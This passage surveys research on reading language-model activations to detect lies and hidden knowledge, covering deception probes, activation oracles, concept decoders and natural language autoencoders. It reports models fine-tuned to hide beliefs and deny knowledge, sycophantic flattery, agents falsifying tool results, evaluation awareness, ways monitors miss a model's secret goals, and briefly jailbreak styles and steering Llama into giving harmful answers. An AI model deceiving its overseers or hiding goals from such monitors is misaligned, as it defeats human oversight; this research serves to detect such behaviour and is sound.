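A model that had learned during its main training to conceal something might not keep the truth so separate from its answer. Researchers would also not know which prompts to compare. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to that situation by applying probes to Chinese models. These models censor certain subjects, so the researchers did not have to plant the secret.

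### New topics, new wording

Since 2025, researchers have mostly asked whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on another. Their answers seemed to conflict at first. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on three small models. Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on other sets of general-knowledge questions, but probes for specialised fields did not transfer this way. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a broad collection of exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

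Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both can be right, because a model has some truth directions that work for many kinds of statement and others that work for only one. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement, whose truth depended on definitions, facts, logic, a work of fiction or moral judgement. A probe trained on any one kind had an AUC above 0.95 on that kind and worked well on the other four.

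The probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUC of about 0.55. One is flattery, where a user claims to have a PhD and states a preferred answer, and the model abandons its own answer to agree. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie because it is not what the user expects. That label is open to dispute, but the result for flattery is harder to dismiss. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so the shared direction exists, but training on a single kind of truth does not find it.

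Probes trained on ordinary truths seem to have trouble detecting flattery partly because of the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. They detected flattery with an AUC of 0.74 on the raw version of Llama 70B, compared with 0.62 on the chat version. Ying and colleagues also changed a smaller Llama model's activations along the directions they had found. Changes along most of the narrow directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, but changes along the general direction made them slightly less likely. The best direction for monitoring may therefore not be one the model uses to choose its answers.

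In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) estimated how many directions a probe could use to detect deception by repeatedly removing the one they had found and searching for another. They found about 20 in a model with three billion weights and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A small training set isn't enough to tell which of these will still work elsewhere.

A probe trained on the wrong layer can fail badly on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. When the same facts contained a "not", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero, which means they scored nearly all the false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

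Some changes harm probes much less. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on deceptive answers written in many styles and tested them on styles they had not seen. The AUC was 0.979 for a Gemma 3 model with four billion weights and 0.983 for one with 27 billion, although the models lied only because a prompt told them to. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that switching between formal and informal language in medical questions left the truth direction largely intact. Switching to a different question collection broke the probes, even when both collections came from medical exams. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to where a probe will work, since a developer might expect two sets of exam questions to be more alike than a formal and a casual version of one question.

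### Detecting lies

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes the opposite. Testing a lie detector therefore requires a model whose beliefs the researchers know. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of models that others had fine-tuned to lie. It found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a probe that finds no lie could be right, but the test would count it as wrong.

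Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two recent open models that write out their reasoning. One of the new models has a hidden belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses the feminine form *allée*. When asked directly, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user's gender, but answers that it does not. The researchers kept only answers with clear signs of the belief in the reasoning. They also tested the gender models on unfamiliar tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time.

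They tested two kinds of probe. The first follows a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and reads the model's activations on the answer itself. For the second, they asked the model "did you lie?" and read the activation at its yes or no. They set each probe's threshold so that it would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

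| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 on the fine-tuned models, so they ranked a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time. Part of the drop in balanced accuracy must therefore come from a threshold that no longer suited the answers. Fine-tuning seems to have hurt only the "did you lie?" probe. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same gender secret in the original models, that probe scored 0.85. The probe on the answer was already close to chance there, so it did poorly on this type of lie even without fine-tuning.

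A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the fine-tuned models. The comparison favours this language model, because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Lies told on instruction do not seem harder to detect in larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with between two billion and a trillion weights, and found that detection improved with the model's general ability. This trend matters because much of the evidence on probes comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which a ranking they cite now places below a reasoning model with only two billion weights. But they did not test whether the trend holds for lies that come from training, and outside researchers cannot probe the leading companies' closed models.

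### The same words, true or false

A probe can also appear to detect lies when it has learned to recognise a phrase. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four open models. In one part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. A probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B ranked these lies above honest answers with an AUC of 0.936. But 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and few of the honest answers were. Checking whether the reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUC of 0.916.

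Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. To look for knowledge itself, they took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They attached the same denial to each question and calculated the difference between the average activations of the two groups. This gave a direction for "knows the answer" that did not depend on the wording of the reply.

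They compared it with 1,000 random directions. With so few examples, some random directions separate lies from honest denials by luck, so the table gives the AUC that only one in 40 of them exceeded.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions (top 1 in 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

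The Gemma result is weak evidence because it rests on 34 lies that share only their opening sentence. In Llama and Mistral, the activations seem to differ between false and true denials that use the same words. But the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the direction may partly reflect differences between the questions.

The rest of Liars' Bench shows the familiar drop in probe performance when the kind of lie changes. On Llama, probes trained on one data set had an average AUC of 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the others. Al Zami and colleagues did better without labelled lies. They had the model play honest and deceptive characters and used the difference between its average activations in the two roles, which gave an AUC of 0.916. The same method gave only 0.453 on Qwen, worse than chance.

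### What a good AUC hides

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks cases. Someone who monitors a model has to set a threshold, and honest answers will usually far outnumber lies. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If a model gave 100,000 answers and 100 of them were lies, a detector that performed this well would catch 47 lies and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 22 would be real.

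The threshold is also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools under pressure, a probe for falsified results had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when false alarms were allowed on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they were allowed on 1%. The runs came from Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the transcripts. The probe can therefore pick up signs of falsification in the text, but not anything that Gemini represented internally and did not write down.

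More flexible detectors have also generalised poorly to new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models to detect whether they had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types. The researchers suspect that some of the examples labelled as lies were not lies. In one setting, a model picks a wrong answer because a star marks it, then justifies the choice without mentioning the star. The part of the computation that writes the justification may have no information about the star's influence, in which case there is no lie to detect. When a stronger model reviewed the study's labels, about a quarter of them changed.

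Asking a capable model to identify lies can work better than using a probe. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, without any special training, identified lies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. In July 2026, EleutherAI took part in Aletheia's Quest, a month-long lie-detection competition with 19 teams. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winning entry among those with access to activations relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. They estimate that their ordinary labelled probe would have come fifth of 30 on the eight data sets they could read, with an average AUC of 0.784.

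## Language models trained to answer questions about activations (from 2024)

A probe is trained to answer one question. To ask another, a researcher has to collect new labelled examples and train a new probe, so she has to know in advance what to look for. Since 2024, researchers have tried to build language models that accept any question about a target model's activations. These models receive the activations and a question in plain words, such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?", and write a reply.

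The early versions, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), involved no training. A researcher copies an activation from the target model and inserts it into a prompt for a second copy of the same model, in place of a word. If the activation comes from the phrase "the World Cup winner Italy" and the prompt begins "The official currency of", the second copy may continue with "the euro". This works to some extent because both copies have the same weights. But the model's first layers normally receive the numbers that represent single words, which differ from activations in the middle of the network. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) attributed the brittleness of both methods to this mismatch and trained the second copy to handle it.

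### LatentQA

To train a reader, Pan and colleagues needed activations paired with questions and correct answers. Nobody can look at an activation and write down what it contains, so they gave the target model an instruction and asked about the instruction instead. They built and used each example in four steps:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview writes an instruction (such as "Imagine you are a pirate"), a user's message (such as a question about the colour of the sky) and a reply that obeys the instruction.
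2. It also writes questions about the instruction and its consequences, with answers. For "How will the assistant speak?", the answer would be "Like a pirate".
3. The target model, Llama 3 8B, reads the instruction and the message, and a program copies its activations from layer 15, near the middle.
4. A second copy of Llama, the *decoder*, receives these activations at its first layer, followed by the question. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to make the correct answer more likely.

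Pan and colleagues' full dataset had 16,732 examples, in which an instruction gave the model a goal, a character to play or some facts to use. If the decoder received the activations for the instruction, it could simply recover the words from the residual stream. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore gave it only the activations for the later text, which still contain traces of the instruction because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens.

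The trained decoder read activations much better than the untrained methods. On six kinds of factual question, such as which sport an athlete plays, it was right 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for probes trained on each kind of question. The probe results came from earlier work, and the probes did better than the decoder on athletes' positions. This test doesn't require the decoder to read much from the activation, because if it recovers only the name LeBron James, it can supply "basketball" from its own knowledge.

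In a harder test, a model followed a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person. The decoder received only the activations for the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the whole conversation, including the model's replies. When the 25 possible characters were all scientists, the decoder's accuracy in identifying them was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. In one case, the model mentioned a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. When asked for the character's most famous discovery, the decoder named information theory, which is Shannon's.

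Researchers can also use the decoder to change the target model. They choose a question and the answer they would like to be true, and a program calculates how the activations would have to change to make the decoder more likely to give that answer. The program then adjusts the target model's weights to produce that change. Pan and colleagues used this method to make Llama slightly less biased. In pairs of sentences that differed only in a stereotype, Llama had found the stereotyped sentence more likely 64.3% of the time, and this fell to 60.9%. They also steered Llama towards being a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist. It then gave harmful answers to all 30 of their harmful requests and to 26 of 30 harmless ones, compared with none before. The decoder must therefore respond to something in the activations that affects behaviour, but this does not show that its answers are correct.

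### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a reader that could answer questions very different from those in its training. They trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

- LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing data sets, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" or "Is this statement true?"
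- *Context prediction*, in which the oracle receives the activations for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the 1 to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them.

Context prediction needs no labels because the text supplies the answers, so developers can make as many examples as they like. The oracle can't succeed by copying the tokens whose activations it receives, because those tokens never overlap with the ones it has to write.

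The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the target model's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that placeholder:

*new h = h + |h| × v / |v|*

The bars stand for the length of a vector. If *h* has a length of 5 and *v* a length of 200, the program shrinks *v* to a length of 5 before adding it. The program therefore adds activations from different layers, and differences between two activations, at the same strength. Training takes only about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with eight billion weights.

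Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an ordinary model, then tested it on versions of that model that others had fine-tuned to keep a secret. One version gives hints about a secret word but never says it, as in the game Taboo. Another has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it. A third follows an extra instruction, given in encoded form, without revealing it. The oracle's training included no activations from any fine-tuned model.

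The oracle identified the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also did better than the earlier tools on gender. But a method that doesn't use activations did better than the oracle on one of the three secrets. This method has the model continue a user's message that begins with words such as "The secret is".

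In a fourth test, the target models had been fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, and a second language model, the auditor, had to work out from the oracle's answers what the fine-tuning had changed. The auditor scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject of the fine-tuning but missed that the advice was harmful. The oracle needed no tuning to match the score of an earlier tool, which its developers had tuned on about 100 trial runs for each task.

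The text the model was reading never contained these secrets, but it might have contained hints of them. *PersonaQA*, a test of invented biographies, provides far fewer hints. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the lives of 100 fictional people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. The open models' oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned models themselves could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly. But they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the activation for a name may not contain the facts in a stable form.

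Variety in the training data seems to matter as well as quantity. Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples but replaced many of the questions with context prediction, and the oracle improved on most tests. It improved again when trained on the full million examples.

### Predictive concept decoders

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make answers traceable by putting a concept bottleneck between the target model and the model that answers questions about it. This design leaves the target model unchanged, whereas the bottleneck models of 2020 had to make their predictions through concepts.

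An *encoder* compares each activation *a* with 32,768 learned directions, its concepts, and keeps only the *k* highest scores:

*output = W_emb × TopK(W_enc × a + b)*

The matrix *W_enc* and the constants *b* produce the scores, and TopK sets all but the *k* largest to zero. *W_emb* then turns the result back into a list that a language model can take as input. If *k* were 2 and four concepts scored 7, 3, 0.5 and 6, the encoder would keep the 7 and the 6. Huang and colleagues used a *k* of 16 for each token. A decoder then answers questions from these concepts alone. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on concepts that help with many different questions.

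The first stage of training uses passages of ordinary web text, each cut into three pieces of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations for the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The training target is the text's actual continuation. Huang and colleagues also tried training on Llama's own predictions, but the results were slightly worse.

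In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status. The labels depend on Llama's behaviour, because the researchers kept a conversation only if Llama's answers to several questions in it consistently fitted the assumption.

An automated system wrote a description of each concept, so that people can look up what information the decoder received. In one test, Llama refused 50 dangerous requests, usually citing the user's safety. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. This supports the decoder's mentions of liability less than it seems to, because the description also mentions full stops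 and references to future events, so the concept might be active for many harmless requests too.

A better-supported example is Llama's frequent claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of these cases, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90%. Reading the numbers as dates would explain the mistake, since 9 November comes after 9 September. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake.

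The descriptions do not always reveal what the decoder uses. In one conversation, a user asked about hormones and Llama assumed that the user was male. The concepts that Huang and colleagues list as relevant are described as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". The decoder can use these concepts as evidence that the user is a man, but someone reading only the descriptions might conclude that the conversation was about Jeff and Luis. The encoder also passes on exact scores, which can leak information as in earlier concept bottlenecks.

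The bottleneck made some tasks harder and others easier. For questions about the user, the decoder eventually matched a version that received the full activations. Huang and colleagues also tested *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. When a jailbreak disguised a request for dangerous instructions as a dream, the decoder recognised the danger in 50% of cases, and every other method did so in less than 30%. But for a more complicated jailbreak, which splits the request into three separate words, removing the bottleneck after training more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

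A decoder trained with the bottleneck but run without it also recognised jailbreaks much more often than one that never had a bottleneck. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck forces the decoder to pick up finer detail during training. If so, part of the benefit comes from better training and doesn't depend on the final answers being traceable.

More training data made the concepts easier to understand at first, but improvement slowed after about 100 million tokens. By then, a *sparse autoencoder* that could use 50 concepts at a time produced concepts that were easier to describe. A sparse autoencoder is an older method that learns a list of concepts by rebuilding the activation from a few of them.

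### Vague and invented answers

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested public activation oracles on a range of safety questions. They got some useful answers on tasks close to the oracles' training but little from other tasks, and they found it very difficult to judge how well the oracles worked. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), describes answers too vague to be proved wrong. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers.

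An oracle's correct answer may reveal nothing beyond the text the model processed. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby text, so it can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls *text inversion*. Suppose a user has written that he is furious about a late parcel, and an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is angry. An oracle that recovers the word "furious" can answer yes without reading anything about the model's view. The oracle is also a capable language model and may already know the answer. Separate experiments test whether activation readers provide information beyond what the prompt shows.

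The AI company Anthropic reported similar problems in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewordings of the questions moved the oracles' scores up or down by about 10 percentage points. For one test, the researchers might ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second wording suggests an answer, and an oracle can answer "yes" whatever the activation contains.

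In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked why Claude had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did. The oracle replied with an unrelated theory that users choose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. The researchers find such fabrications harder to recognise than those in a general description, because the oracle can make up a plausible story to fit the question. They trained these oracles only on LatentQA's questions, and think this probably made both problems worse.

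Hoping that a better starting point would help, the researchers took the text-writing half of a natural language autoencoder, which had already learned to describe activations, and fine-tuned it to answer questions. The resulting oracles did better than one that started from plain Claude, but further training of the autoencoder did not reliably improve the oracle made from it. Oracles first trained to reproduce the preceding text were often about as good and took less compute to train. However, after two or three million examples of that training, some oracles in one test tried to reproduce the earlier text instead of answering the question.

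### What a known prompt cannot teach

Many of these problems come from the labels. LatentQA bases its labels on instructions that its developers wrote, so every question is about something a person could have read in the prompt. A decoder can get a perfect score by recovering the instruction and inferring the answer from it. Leaving out the instruction's activations makes this harder, but the decoder can still use traces of the instruction in later activations.

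The labels can also be false, because they record what the target model was told to be rather than how it represents itself. Pan and colleagues had o1 write the example replies because Llama did not always follow the instructions. If Llama is told to be a pirate but its activations contain no plan to talk like one, the decoder is still trained to answer "Like a pirate". These labels therefore reward a human simulator as much as a direct translator, and may favour the simulator where the two differ.

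Training teaches the decoder to guess when the activation lacks the information needed to answer. Suppose the activation has lost most of the detail in an instruction, and four answers are equally likely. The decoder gets the best training score by giving each a probability of 25%. But it has to write one of them, and it will be wrong three times out of four. Its answer will sound as certain as any other, because no answer in the training data says that the activation does not contain the information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the risk of training a decoder to invent answers, and Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles never learned to express uncertainty.

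No such labels exist for the questions that auditors most want to ask. Nobody can write an instruction that reliably gives a model a secret goal of its own and also supplies the correct description of that goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that supervised training covers only the narrow range of cases where researchers know what the activations contain, and that an oracle has to generalise to everything else. Their method trains on reconstruction, which needs no labels.

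### Repairs

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic design but replaces the questions, taking the labels from what the target model goes on to write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, which the oracle has to answer from the activations for the first part. Sonnet is instructed to choose questions that are hard to answer from the words of the first part but that might plausibly be answered from the activations. For example, one question might be whether the model will soon abandon its current approach, when the text so far gives no sign of this.

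They measured the effect with a new collection of tests, AObench, whose combined score is zero for guessing. Replacing LatentQA with the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. They made three other changes:

- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, starting a little beyond the middle of the network, instead of one.
- They took the text for context prediction from the target model's own reasoning, not from the web.
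- They doubled the strength at which the activations enter the oracle.

With all four changes, the score reached 0.435, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The stronger signal alone raised the score for avoiding fabrications from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in ability as marginal, but the improvement in everyday use as substantial. They also warn that the language models that graded the open-ended answers were inconsistent.

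Some of the earlier failures came from how performance was measured. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to almost any yes-or-no question. In a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user than when it wasn't, with an AUC of 0.83. Its probabilities contained information that its yes-or-no answers didn't show, as with the lie detectors whose thresholds no longer suited the answers.

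The oracle can also look worse than it is when it is given too few activations. In a test by Bauer and colleagues, the original oracle had to explain why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last token's activation and 2.10 when given the last 50, which was higher than the score of an ordinary copy of the model that read the full text. Its answers also contained fewer fabrications when it was given more activations.

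Users can filter out many of the remaining made-up answers by asking the same question repeatedly. In one version of the Taboo test, the oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each case and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. In 100 cases, a user would get about 18 right answers, one wrong answer and 81 cases with no answer.

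Bauer and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded specific and useful answers, but it improved some test results and worsened others. The main difficulty was finding a language model that could reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. When they trained oracles on particular tasks, the oracles could match simple probes but never clearly beat them, so a probe may be enough for someone who already knows which question to ask and has labels for it.

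Later in 2026, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used a newer recipe by Choi and colleagues, in which every layer of the target model feeds the matching layer of the oracle. For a quarter of the training examples, the oracle had to predict the target model's replies or its next reasoning step. Half of the rest were questions about the user, and the other half were web text to predict.

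Questions to an oracle still need careful wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", meaning under test or in real use. Because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last, the researchers also ask with the options reversed and average the two results. This removes one known bias, but it can't be done for open questions, which have no options to reverse.

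### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on a suspect model's own activations were worse at auditing it than other oracles. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same training tasks. The table shows how often three kinds of oracle named the secret word of a model that was trained only on the game and was willing to give hints.

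| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble reading "leaf" but could still read "moon", and the reverse was true of the "moon" oracle. The same pattern appeared when Bersia and Gaintseva trained one model to keep both secrets, so the problem comes from the oracle rather than the model it reads. The differences were smaller with models that had learned to refuse all requests for the secret, partly because every oracle did worse on them.

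The oracle still receives information about the secret word. A probe on its late layers could identify the word well above chance, even when the oracle gave a different one. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from one part of the network at a time, the probability of the right word recovered most with layers 18 to 23. The middle layers therefore seem to change how the oracle uses the information, without removing it.

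A likely reason, which they did not test directly, is that traces of the secret are present in most or all of the training activations but rarely help answer the training questions. An oracle that answered "leaf" whenever it found a trace of leaves would nearly always be wrong, so training would teach it to ignore the trace. A real model's secret goal could have the same effect if it left traces in most of the model's activations.

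Repeating a question would not necessarily expose such a gap, because the affected oracles were often confident in the wrong word and ten answers might well agree. An oracle trained on the original model avoids this problem. Bersia and Gaintseva found that it could often name the word even when the model was writing uninformative text. But an auditor may have no clean original, because if an unwanted trait arose during a model's main training, every later version may have it.

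Bauer and colleagues had suggested training oracles directly on fine-tuned models, to make them better at finding what fine-tuning had changed. Training each oracle on many different models might prevent blind spots, since no single secret would be present throughout the training data. Bersia and Gaintseva trained each oracle on only one model, so they did not test this.

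## Natural language autoencoders: descriptions trained by reconstruction (2026)

Activation oracles need labelled questions for training, but training by reconstruction does not. If a text describes an activation well enough, a second model should be able to rebuild the activation from the text, and a program can measure how close the result is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method based on this idea in May 2026. They train two language models together: a *verbaliser*, which turns an activation into a description, and a *reconstructor*, which turns the description back into an activation. The pair is called a *natural language autoencoder* because an autoencoder is a network that learns to compress data and then restore it, and here the compressed form is English text.

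The idea goes back at least to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 competition. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, which they called a Consistency Lens. Slava Chalnev built a working version independently of Anthropic and described it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

### From activation to text and back

The verbaliser is a full copy of the target model. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a placeholder where the activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, totalling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from, which for the Claude models was usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. It reads the description, then multiplies its own activation at the last token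 by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant.

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between each original activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*:

*loss = the average of |h − ĥ|²*

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to a length of 1, so only its direction matters. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that this discards any information in the original length.

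A loss is hard to interpret alone, so they report the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE = 1 − loss / variance*

The variance is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. It equals the loss of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always outputs the average activation. If the loss is 0.15 and the variance is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. With the same loss and a variance of 0.2, the FVE would be 0.25. Two autoencoders with the same FVE can therefore have different losses if their activations vary by different amounts.

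### The warm start

Before fine-tuning, a copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*, which is ordinary fine-tuning on examples written by another model. They cut off text passages at random points and save the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each cut-off passage and lists the four or five features that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next.

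One passage, about a purge at the Korean royal court in 1519, stops in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude noted that the rest of "Joseon Dynasty" had to follow and that the passage had the formal style of a historical chronicle. The verbaliser learns to produce such a summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage the FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

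Claude sees the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be processing. They have the same weakness as the labels in LatentQA, because they train the verbaliser to say what a well-informed reader would say about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, so that Claude would have no assistant character to speculate about, but they didn't study the effect carefully.

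### Training by reconstruction

The second stage needs no summaries. It repeats four steps:

1. A program takes a batch of activations from the target model, and the verbaliser writes descriptions of them.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each description.
3. The program gives each description a reward, which is higher when the squared error is smaller.
4. It adjusts the verbaliser to make high-reward descriptions more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

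The reconstructor outputs numbers, so the program can train it directly on its errors by ordinary regression. The program has to train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, because it cannot trace the effect of a small change in the verbaliser's weights through a choice of words. For the open models, the verbaliser writes a group of descriptions for each activation, and the program compares their errors. If four descriptions have errors of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, the average is 0.20, so training makes the first description less likely and the last two more likely.

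A penalty keeps the text readable. The program compares the verbaliser's probabilities for each next token with those of the version that came out of the warm start, and uses the KL divergence between them:

*training score = reconstruction reward − β × KL divergence from the warm-start version*

The constant *β* sets the strength of the penalty. A string of meaningless symbols would be extremely unlikely under the warm-start version, so the verbaliser would incur a large penalty for writing it, even if the reconstructor could use it well.

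This training raised the FVE from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, with each doubling of the number of steps adding about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.752 on its training data, according to its model card, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*.

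Using an autoencoder also takes a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for anything longer.

They also checked whether the descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose, using five tests for which they could work out what the activation should contain. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all improved, though some of the gains were small. The Opus autoencoder, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably have done well on all five tests, so the tests show progress during training but not that the descriptions contain anything a reader of the text would miss. The Opus autoencoder had the lowest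 FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests.

### Chalnev's version

Chalnev used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and a different warm start, in which the verbaliser learned from about 50,000 examples of the kind used for activation oracles. In the second stage, which lasted 4,000 training steps, it wrote four descriptions of each activation, each up to 128 tokens long. The penalty compared the verbaliser with the original Qwen model, whereas Anthropic's compares it with the warm-start version.

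The descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but they were much less reliable about the details of the text. In one text, Alice gives some apples to Bob. The description of the activation at "She" kept the structure of the event but changed Alice to Sarah and the apples to marbles.

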